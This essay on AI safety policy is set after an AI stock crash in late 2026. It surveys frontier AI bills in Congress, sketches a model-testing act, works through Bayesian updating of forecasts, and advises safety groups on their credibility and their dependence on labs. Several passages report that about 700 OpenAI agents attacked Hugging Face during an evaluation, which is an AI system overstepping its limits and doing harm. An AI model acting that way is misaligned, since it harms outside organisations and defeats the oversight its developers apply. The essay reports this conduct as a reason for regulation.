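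A safety advocate would have to add at least three things to Ramzanali's proposal. The new regulator would need authority over safety, because the proposal covers only privacy, competition and transparency. It would also need the power to examine models and delay their release. The requirement to treat customers equally would need an exception, or a lab might be unable to restrict its most dangerous hacking tools to vetted customers.

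The third addition is a bankruptcy rule on who may buy a failed lab's model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and which safety duties the buyer takes on. Ramzanali expects courts to auction some data centres after a crash, but his paper has no such rule for the weights, which creditors would also want to sell to the highest bidder.

Senators from both parties spoke at the event on his paper, but they focused on different policies. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event*, Warren discussed debt and the lessons of 2008, accused AI companies of quietly preparing to ask for public money, and called for groundwork for reform "now". Blackburn discussed her own draft of a single national AI rulebook, which would protect children and artists and prevent censorship. Neither endorsed the other's plan in the published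 remarks, so the event is little evidence that they would sponsor the same bill.

### The window after the November 2026 election

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democratic members and their aides have promised many AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026).

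Several proposals on frontier AI already exist, at very different stages of readiness. In the table, NIST stands for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R), Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Require audits, incident reports and outside verification; allow emergency orders | Introduced in July, revision under way |
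| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I), Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (D) | Require a way to shut systems down, and let the government order a shutdown | Lieu plans to push it in 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner (D) | Create a NIST-led process for testing models | Part of a July framework |
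| Cantwell framework | Sen. Maria Cantwell (D) | Enforceable NIST standards, independent audits before release, incident reports | Six principles |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Rep. Ro Khanna (D) | Ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist | Planned |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sen. Josh Hawley (R), Sen. Chris Murphy (D) | Let people sue over hacking by AI agents | Proposed |

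The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a ready proposal. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has tiers of duties, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could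 restrict or suspend it for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, or up to 90 days on a full finding.

This goes well beyond the state disclosure laws, but a developer still wouldn't need approval before releasing a model. The verifier's benchmark is also generous, because safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that to justify a lot of risk.

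The bill's short history shows how publishing a draft early can improve legislation. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July the sponsors turned just one part of the draft into a bill. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that advice from researchers and civil society had improved the bill.

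That version would still have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she hasn't released the full text. Because the bill already existed, she could respond to the election within three weeks with a summary.

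### What to expect in 2027

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of the year, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. This is a journalist's judgement, written the day after the election. He expected Republicans to defy Trump more often, AI companies to soften their opposition, and Trump to be more willing to sign.

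Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so 56 Democrats would have to win over four Republicans, which looks achievable. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members if everyone voted and every Democrat agreed. Trump's signature is therefore the main uncertainty. He regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If share prices keep falling, he may stop protecting the industry, or he may refuse to add to its troubles.

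The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious than Hashim. It expects investigations first, and notes that House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and attention will soon turn to the 2028 presidential election. Comprehensive legislation may therefore not pass without another major incident. A safety provision might have a better chance as part of a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that committee leaders are also arguing over whether a special AI panel should take some of their jurisdiction.

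Social media is a discouraging precedent. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation, and left the platforms mainly to judges and juries.

Whoever is right, this is an unusually easy time to change the text of pending bills, because they all expire when the old Congress ends in January and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The election also makes the invented score of 3 for ready proposals in a continued boom look low. If that score rises above 5.6, ready proposals have a higher expected value than placing evaluators inside labs, which has an expected value of 6.7. At a score of 6, the expected value of ready proposals would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.35 × 9 + 0.15 × 5 = 6.9.

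### How to prepare a proposal

Kingdon's account and the history of these bills suggest the following procedure. No one has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose a problem that several different events could expose. "AI is dangerous" is too broad to legislate about. "Nobody outside the lab has to examine a model before it can do harm" is narrow enough, and a hacking incident or a lab's bankruptcy could bring it to public attention.

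2. Draft the legal text. A list of principles hides the disagreements that will hold up a bill later, such as who counts as a developer. Ask a lawyer who dislikes the idea to look for gaps. Even the published FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*) contains a basic slip. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so its rule for changing the thresholds points to subsections that don't exist.

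3. Settle the legal authority and the cost. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so the important definitions and powers should be in the statute itself. Work out how many people the agency needs and who pays for them. Congress's budget office will publish its own estimate if the bill advances, and a surprise at that point could sink it.

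4. Find sponsors in both parties, preferably on the committee that will handle the bill. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Recruit more than one from each party, because members retire, lose elections and change committees.

5. Build the coalition and agree on its limits. Allies should decide in advance what they would trade for a deal. For example, would they let Congress override stricter state laws in return for mandatory testing? If they first discuss this during a crisis, they may split in public.

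6. Name the events that would trigger action. For each one, write down who calls the sponsors, which bill could carry the text, and what evidence would show that the proposal fits. A group should be able to send a two-page version to Congress within a couple of days.

7. Revise on a schedule. Twice a year is probably enough, with an extra review after an election or a major incident. Check the thresholds, the names of agencies, the sponsors and any new state laws. If nobody would still sponsor the text, rewrite it or drop it.

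Organisations can share most of this work. One with good lawyers could maintain the text while another looks after the relationships in Congress.

### An example of a testing requirement

The following draft is an illustration, and no member of Congress has proposed it. It borrows the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold and its idea of licensed outside examiners, but adds a test before release.

*AI Model Testing Act: working draft*

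1. *Purpose.* [Insert the paragraph for the event that opened the window.]
2. *Covered models.* This Act covers any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also covers any other model that the Secretary of Commerce finds to be comparably able to carry out cyberattacks, help to make weapons of mass destruction or evade human control. The Secretary shall review the threshold every year and may raise or lower it.
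3. *Duty to test.* A developer may not release a covered model, or let it act outside an isolated test environment, until a licensed tester has examined it under section 5.
4. *Testers.* The Secretary shall license testers and assign one to each model. A tester may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer shall provide the model with and without its safeguards, and any records the tester needs. It may ask the Secretary to withhold trade secrets from the public report but may not remove a finding.
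5. *Time limits.* The tester shall report within 45 days. If the tester finds a serious danger, the Secretary has 15 more days to restrict or prohibit use of the model. If the Secretary decides not to act, the Secretary shall publish the reasons.
6. *Cost.* The developer shall pay $5 million per model into a federal testing fund before the test begins.
7. *Sale or bankruptcy.* These duties pass to anyone who acquires the model's weights. No court may approve a sale of the weights to a buyer who has not registered with the Secretary.
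8. *Enforcement.* The Attorney General may ask a court to stop a violation. The fine is $10 million a day or twice the revenue from the model, whichever is greater.
9. *State law.* States may impose stricter requirements.
10. *Review.* The Comptroller General shall report to Congress every two years on whether the tests find real dangers and what they cost.

Only the purpose needs to change with the event:

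- After a crash: "Developers that are short of money have reason to shorten their safety tests, and courts may sell their models to new owners."
- After a security incident: "An AI system has caused [describe the harm], and no law required an outside examination before it could act."
- After an election: "Voters have asked for independent checks on powerful AI, and voluntary agreements let developers choose their own examiners."

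Section 3 covers use inside the lab because a test before public release wouldn't have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during an evaluation. Even this version depends on test environments actually being isolated, so the Secretary would also need standards for them.

The fee of $5 million per model would raise $150 million a year if developers submitted 30 models. That could pay for 30 tests at $3 million each and 200 federal staff at $300,000 each. These are rough assumptions, but the fee could rise a good deal without becoming a real burden, since $5 million is about an hour of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026.

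Companies would fight much harder over the 60 days. In the earlier invented example, each month of delay cost a lab about $420 million in revenue, so the maximum wait would cost about $840 million. A tester could shorten the wait by starting while the lab was running its own checks. The example also explains the unusual fine. If a lab gained $14 million a day by releasing early, it could pay the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine of $10 million and still profit, though the Act also makes wilful violations of emergency orders a crime.

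The Secretary's discretion is probably the weakest part of the draft. An administration that favours the industry could license friendly testers and overrule every warning. An independent commission would be safer, but it would cost more and take longer to set up.

### How a ready proposal can fail

The text of a prepared proposal can go out of date. The federal body that tests AI models began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A bill written in 2024 might name an office that no longer exists under that name. Drafters can avoid this by describing the job and letting a cabinet secretary choose the office.

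Computing thresholds in policy proposals can become dangerously outdated. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it. If investment crashed while AI progress continued, labs would have a strong reason to get the same abilities from less computing power, and dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

Its spending threshold could fail too. Suppose a lab with enough revenue to qualify spends $4 billion a year on AI development, or $12 billion over three years, and then cuts that to $2 billion a year. A little over a year after the cut, its three-year total drops below $10 billion, and the lab no longer needs an outside verifier. The requirement would lapse when a shortage of money gave the lab more reason to take risks.

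A crisis may also expose a different problem from the one a prepared proposal addresses. In November, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset pushed AI to the top of the agenda in Congress. The problem it exposed was chip exports, so it led to a campaign for tighter controls on them. A group with a bill on model testing could use the attention to meet new sponsors, but it would struggle to present testing as the remedy. Voters' anger about data centres poses the same difficulty. When the link is weak, it may be wiser to hold the bill back than to use up its sponsors' goodwill on an argument that few people will believe.

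After a financial crash, lawmakers might pass an economic rescue without addressing AI safety. In 2008 Congress approved $700 billion for the financial system 18 days after Lehman collapsed, but took another 21 months to pass Dodd-Frank. By then the banks had the money and the government had lost its best chance to impose conditions. A safety group should have a version of its proposal short enough to fit into a rescue bill, perhaps just the duty to test models and the rule on selling model weights. Ramzanali opposes a bailout but thinks any aid should bring public benefits in return, so his allies might support such a clause.

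Finally, a law can disappear when attention fades. Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version that lacks many of its safety and testing requirements, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report their safety tests lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. Warren's consumer agency has survived, but in 2025 Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half.

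Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, and fees from developers make an agency less dependent on each year's budget. Duties that start soon after passage are also harder to repeal, because companies will already have paid to comply by the time opponents try. Romano, by contrast, later recommended that laws passed in a crisis expire unless Congress renews them. This would remove bad rules, but in AI safety it would also let a recovering industry get rid of good ones by waiting for the expiry date. The draft above instead requires a public review every two years and keeps the duty to test in force unless Congress votes to end it.

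## Making claims that survive a crash

A ready proposal is of little use if legislators no longer trust the people who wrote it. Advocates are most likely to lose that trust if they told politicians that AI would advance quickly and cited rising investment as proof.

### Why AI policy may be overexposed

Leicht compares the policy debate to an investor who has put too much money into one asset, because so many experts owe their standing to having predicted fast progress. By his account, they have also tended to show policymakers the most impressive test results and investment figures and to avoid gloomier notes. If AI shares crash, he expects four consequences:

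- Advocates lose credibility. Policymakers keep old memos and meeting notes, and will notice when someone changes their story. The AI companies are the most exposed, because they made the boldest predictions in public.
- Policies that promote AI lose support. Environmentalists, copyright advocates and unions opposed some of the permits and subsidies that the industry received, and they would treat the losses as proof that they had been right.
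- Laws against catastrophic risks get harder to pass, because they depend on a belief in rapid progress. When Leicht wrote in 2025, he thought such laws had no political home. The right disliked regulation, and the left doubted that AI was advancing so fast.
- Populist attacks on AI become more attractive. A politician could dismiss any serious claim about AI's effects by saying that the bubble had burst.

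The forum writer who warned in 2024 that AI shares could halve had made a similar prediction. He expected people who had sounded the alarm to look foolish for a while, and policy change to be harder for some years. He thought this reaction was likely, though he didn't think it would be rational.

This autumn is an early test, but only of a price fall. Companies are still buying chips, as shown by Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, which was more than double that of a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). So far, Leicht's prediction about populism looks right, but events came in a different order. Voters turned against data centres before the steepest falls, and investors' fear of what the winners would do contributed to those falls.

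Safety laws didn't lose ground in the first few days after the sell-off on 5 November. Trump then said he "doesn't mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, according to Information Age's *Tech shares hammered as US voters reject data centres*. He has also ruled out "robust regulation", so his comments may not mean much.

The most outdated part of Leicht's account is its description of the left. Senator Bernie Sanders now cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

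It is too early to judge whether advocates have lost credibility, but polls from September offer a baseline. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". About 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Repeating both questions now could show whether the price fall has changed these views.

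### How much a crash should change beliefs

Suppose someone puts the chance of fast AI progress over the next few years at 60%. They think investment has a 30% chance of crashing in that period if progress is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow. Then investment crashes, and they have no other news about AI. Bayes' rule gives their new estimate:

P(fast | crash) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.38 = 47%

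Progress is fast in 60 of 100 imagined futures, and 18 of those 60 include a crash. Progress is slow in the other 40, and 20 of those include a crash. Of the 38 futures with a crash, 18 have fast progress.

The claim that a crash refutes the risk requires a much bigger change than this. To lower the estimated chance of fast progress from 60% to 5%, a crash would have to be almost 30 times as likely under slow progress as under fast progress. That is hard to believe, since the internet kept spreading after the dot-com bust. Slow progress wouldn't remove the danger either. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% with fast progress and 4% with slow progress, the crash would lower the overall risk only from 7.6% to 6.8%.

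The crash is still evidence, because on these numbers it lowers the estimate by 13 points. It would be uninformative only if a crash were equally likely in both cases, but disappointing products are one reason investors leave. On the same numbers, a period without a crash should raise the estimate to 68%. So an advocate who used rising investment as evidence of progress has to accept falling investment as evidence against it.

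The cause of a crash matters too. A collapse in investment after several new models had failed to beat the old ones might be five times as likely under slow progress, which would lower the estimate to 23%. A crash caused only by higher interest rates might not change the estimate at all. An organisation should write down its probabilities for different kinds of crash in advance, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose the most convenient cause.

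Direct evidence about capabilities can outweigh evidence from the market. On 5 November, the day of the post-election sell-off, METR published an assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). If such a finding is three times as likely when progress is fast as when it isn't, it raises the probability of fast progress from 47% to 73%.

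A factor of three may be too high, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. With a factor of 1.5, the estimate rises only to 57%.

### What failed warnings do to trust

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that similar tornadoes caused 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries in areas where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical measure of how much areas differ. Presumably people there had become less willing to take shelter, but the study didn't measure behaviour.

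Later research was less clear. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict whether residents said they took protective action. Most people also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The casualty figures deserve more weight because surveys record what people say they do, but repeated false alarms may do less damage than forecasters fear.

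A laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests a remedy. Participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. A modest cut in false alarms barely affected how often they followed the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

An AI warning differs from a tornado warning because people may wait years to learn whether it was right, and may disagree even then. GPT-5 is a closer example. Two days after its disappointing release in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, treating one disappointing product as evidence against a whole field. Yet METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which was roughly on trend and up from about an hour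 and a half for OpenAI's best model in April.

The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity 13 months later, though much had happened in the meantime, including the attack on Hugging Face. If AI progress continued through a crash, new models and incidents would probably restore some of the advocates' credibility. If progress stalled, they might not, and people who had confidently predicted fast progress would deserve some of the blame.

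Forecasters can also correct themselves before anyone forces them to. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of its other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three.

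They could do this only because they had published numbers and dates. It was still a self-assessment, and nobody has shown that it made policymakers trust them more. An earlier correction had also drawn the kind of unkind press coverage that Leicht had warned about. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that the group had moved its forecasts to later dates, under a headline about an expert delaying AI's possible destruction of humanity.

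### When to speak up and when to keep quiet

Leicht advises people who tied themselves to aggressive predictions to keep a low profile after a crash and return once interest in AI picks up. He thought in 2025 that it was already too late to hedge, because politicians hadn't noticed the caveats in old predictions and sceptics would quote any new caution as a sign of collapse. In his view, Altman suggested there was a bubble to protect himself, and policymakers saw through it.

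This is good advice for a commentator whose best-known claims were about early dates or enormous investments. It is much worse for a group with a bill to reintroduce in January, because the group would miss its policy window. METR can't go quiet either without abandoning its job. Such groups can still follow part of the advice by not reopening arguments about their old predictions, but if a legislator asks about a failed prediction, the group should say plainly that it was wrong.

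The 2024 forum writer wanted advocates to say on the record that a crash was possible. He also wanted less hype about short-term capabilities, because the hype makes the case for safety work seem to depend on those capabilities. Going on record works only before a crash. It is too late to get credit for predicting that AI shares might fall, but investment hasn't crashed, so an organisation can still go on record about that. Using the example odds from earlier, it could write: "We think there is a 35% chance that AI investment crashes by the end of 2028. If it does, we think AI will probably keep improving."

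Leicht objects that sceptics will use such a sentence. That is a real drawback in a press release but a small one in a memo to a congressional office. He also points out that policymakers keep their notes, which is a reason to put the sentence in the memo, where they can find it after a crash.

Remmelt's coalition of groups that already dislike AI would change who delivers the message, and the message would no longer depend on predictions of superhuman AI. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, is already an example. In its *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer calls AI executives untrustworthy but says the technology they are building is dangerous. A crash would hardly embarrass her, because she hasn't staked her reputation on the companies' success.

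This approach is most likely to work when the public is angry and the aim is something like liability or worker protection. It helps much less with a law on testing frontier models, because somebody still has to explain why those models are dangerous. New messengers who repeat the same forecasts will have the same problem when the forecasts fail.

### Claims based on tests and incidents

Several safety organisations have argued this autumn from evidence that doesn't depend on share prices. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a video and podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin cites METR's findings, polls and the Hugging Face attack. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, organised a statement about the risks Anthropic is taking, with more than 1,000 signatories. It came out the day before the company's share offering (Hiscott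 and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

Claims that a crash wouldn't affect can still be too loose. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the median AI researcher in surveys by the research group AI Impacts sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". In the group's 2023 survey, the median was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording, and both versions also counted outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose power. A hostile staffer could find this discrepancy in minutes.

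Warnings from insiders are vulnerable in another way. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams describes him as implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If the proof fails, advocates who quoted Wang will look gullible. And if Leicht is right that a crash would hurt the companies' own reputations most, their executives will be poor sources to cite after one.

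The table rewrites three typical claims. The first has no particular source. Zvi made a version of the second in *AI #195* on 19 November, though he added that it might not happen. The third is Hinton's recent warning to Congress. The probabilities in the right-hand column are only examples.

| Typical claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Companies are spending $700 billion on AI this year, so transformative AI must be close. | In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. We think there is a 60% chance that METR will report an equal or faster pace at a leading lab by the end of 2027. |
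| Superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. | METR found in November 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, without human help, to the most important parts of training a model. We think there is a 20% chance that METR will report that it can by the end of November 2027. |
| Congress has maybe a year left to act. | In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. We think there is a 75% chance that a lab will confirm another break-in by its agents at an outside organisation during 2027. |

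If AI shares halve again, none of the rewritten claims needs to change. If progress stalls, the first will probably turn out wrong, as it should. An organisation that had given that claim a 60% chance of being right could point out that it had allowed a 40% chance of being wrong.

The drawback is that "a 20% chance" sounds weaker than "within a year", and a politician may take it to mean only that the event probably won't happen. Comparing the probability with the time needed to prepare addresses this. Congress took almost two years after Lehman's collapse to pass Dodd-Frank, so even a 20% chance within one year is a reason to start drafting legislation.

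Some warnings will also turn out wrong because people acted on them. If Congress passed a strict testing law in the spring, there might be no break-in in 2027 to confirm the warning. Forecasters should therefore state what they expect if nothing changes, for example by adding "unless a new law requires outside tests".

Organisations should keep all their dated forecasts, including the failed ones, on one public page and grade them every year. If an organisation gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, it should expect about three not to happen. If six or more don't happen, it was probably overconfident, because that would occur less than 5% of the time if the probabilities were right. However, forecasts about AI tend to fail together, so one bad year is weaker evidence of overconfidence than this calculation suggests.

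### Did safety regulation cause the crash?

Some commentators already blame regulation for the fall in AI shares. The Blaze's *Stocks plummet amid Democrat calls to end AI, wiping out trillions* (2026) attributes the sell-off on 5 November to a post by Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari, who had called for a pause on advanced AI development the day before. Hot Air's *Thanks, Democrats* (2026) blames the party's agenda more broadly, though it also says AI stocks were in a bubble.

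The charge has some basis, so a safety group that denies any connection will look dishonest. Investors feared a crackdown on AI and data centres, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Warnings about AI may have moved prices too. In September, the Nasdaq fell 147 points, well under 1%, on the first trading day after lab executives called for slower development (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026).

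But IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion Over Fears of Democrats' Promise* (2026) points out that no new restriction had come into force before the November sell-off. Technology shares had also begun falling before the election. On 30 October, Rapley (2026) was already writing about a crash in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic*. An editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) calls the election the immediate catalyst but traces the start of the wider sell-off to disappointing guidance on cloud revenue from Google's parent, Alphabet.

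Later falls had several possible causes. For the 20 November fall, NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists higher interest rates and the turmoil at Nvidia as well as the election. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) puts slow returns on AI spending first.

The regulation that investors feared was also mostly about data centres. Voters backed new restrictions on data centres or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The campaigns had focused on the environment, noise and electricity bills. During trading on 5 November, Hot Air reported that the chipmakers AMD and Micron were down about 15%, while Microsoft and Meta, which develop AI models, were down less than 5%. These losses fit the explanation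 that investors feared data centre regulation, but they are only weak evidence for it because chipmakers' shares usually swing more.

It also helps to distinguish the trigger from the weakness that made the fall so large. Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, thinks American politics may have been the trigger, but she argues that investors had known for months about the industry's debts, doubtful revenue and circular financing. More than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. The same election would probably have done less damage to an industry with sounder finances.

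These explanations all come from journalists and investors writing within days or weeks of the fall. An economist could compare how AI shares moved when testing bills advanced with how they moved when data-centre restrictions advanced. Until someone does, nobody can say how much of the fall came from fear of safety rules.

A group that supports a testing law could reply to the charge like this:

*Fear of new rules contributed to the fall on 5 November. But AI shares were already falling, no new restrictions had taken effect, and investors were also worried about debt, interest rates and slow returns. We want outsiders to test powerful models before release. Under our proposal, a developer would pay $5 million per model and wait at most 60 days.*

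The fee and the waiting time come from the draft testing act above. Another group would use its own figures, and it should admit that the wait could cost a large lab far more than the fee.

A group that wants a pause or a ban on superintelligence can't give this answer, because its policy would reduce investment if it worked. It has to argue that the reduction is justified. The charge will also be harder to answer if the group's members have celebrated falling share prices or, like Remmelt, described a crash as an opportunity.

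## Building relationships beyond the AI labs

Legislators find it easier to dismiss a safety organisation that depends on the companies it criticises. A group that tests a lab's models needs the lab to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to phrase its findings gently. If the lab runs out of money or changes owners, the group may lose much of its work.

### What the labs provide, and what a crash would change

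Access is the most valuable thing labs provide. Nobody outside a lab can test an unreleased model without the lab's permission. Labs also share training data and monitoring records, and sometimes give testers free computing time. They employ many of the field's researchers, so people at small non-profits may hope to work at a lab. Their executives can be political allies too, as campaigners found when Amodei called for a slower pace of development.

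Labs can ask for a lot in return, partly because their investment gives them bargaining power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Suppliers that expect this money have a reason to defend Anthropic in Washington. If Anthropic stopped paying, they would become creditors with very different interests. Promises of growth would also be less persuasive, since a governor has little reason to protect a company that has just cancelled a data centre.

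Lobbying could stay well funded even if AI investment fell. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. That is about 0.2% of the $45 billion that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026, so even a lab that had to halve its spending could afford lobbyists.

Trained models are files, so they would survive a crash, and a lab that can't afford to train a new model could still run or sell the old one. Labs are less certain to keep their skilled staff. Leicht expects many to stay because they believe in the work. But Disney has agreed to hire at least 60 employees of Character.AI, a bankrupt chatbot company, for about $60 million a year, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. That is most of the workforce, and their annual pay is nearly twice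 the winning bid for the company's app, brand and AI models. Dick (2026) points out in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value* that the value of an AI company can depend on unfinished technology and the people who know how to develop it.

### A dependency review

An organisation can find out how exposed it is by going through its relationships with labs one at a time.

1. List everything the organisation receives from each lab, including models, data, money, computing credits and public endorsements. Include favours that nobody wrote down.
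2. Find the document behind each item and decide whether it is binding. A signed contract with a fixed term usually is. A blog post or a friendly email usually isn't.
3. Name the person who could withdraw the item, and the notice they would have to give. If one enthusiastic executive arranged the access, ask whether a successor would keep it.
4. Work out who would inherit the relationship if another company bought the lab, and who would inherit it if the lab went bankrupt and sold its assets. The answer may be nobody.
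5. Count the staff whose work would stop within a month of losing each item.
6. Look for shared causes of failure. Labs that rent chips from the same cloud company could get into trouble together.
7. For each item, renegotiate, find a substitute or accept the risk in writing. Repeat the review every six months, and whenever a lab changes owner or fails to raise money.

A hypothetical testing group has 20 staff, a budget of $8 million and contracts with three labs. The probabilities in the last row are guesses its director might make.

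| | Lab A: listed, with plenty of cash | Lab B: dependent on its next funding round | Lab C: part of a large technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the group receives | Unreleased models and internal records | Unreleased models and $2 million a year | Early access and computing credits |
| Is it binding? | For one year, with 90 days' notice | For six months, with 30 days' notice | Partly; the lab sets the amount of access each quarter |
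| Who could withdraw it? | Chief executive | Finance chief, under pressure from creditors | Head of the research division |
| Who would inherit it? | A buyer of the whole company | Possibly nobody | The parent company, which could close the division |
| Staff who depend on it | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of losing it within a year of a crash | 10% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives an expected loss of 1 person's work at Lab A, 3 at Lab B and 0.8 at Lab C. Lab B therefore needs attention first, although Lab A supports more of the group's work.

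Lab B also pays a quarter of the budget. If it went bankrupt with six months of fees unpaid, it would owe the group $1 million, and the group would rank behind any lenders with a claim on specific assets. If the group recovered ten cents on the dollar, it would get $100,000. A bankruptcy court can also make creditors return some payments they received for old debts in the 90 days before the filing. Charging in advance avoids both problems.

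The group should then keep copies of its tools and results outside Lab B's systems and prepare tests that the six staff could run on open models instead. It could ask Lab A for notice of a sale and the right to finish any test under way. It needs a guaranteed minimum of access from Lab C.

### How Character.AI sold its models

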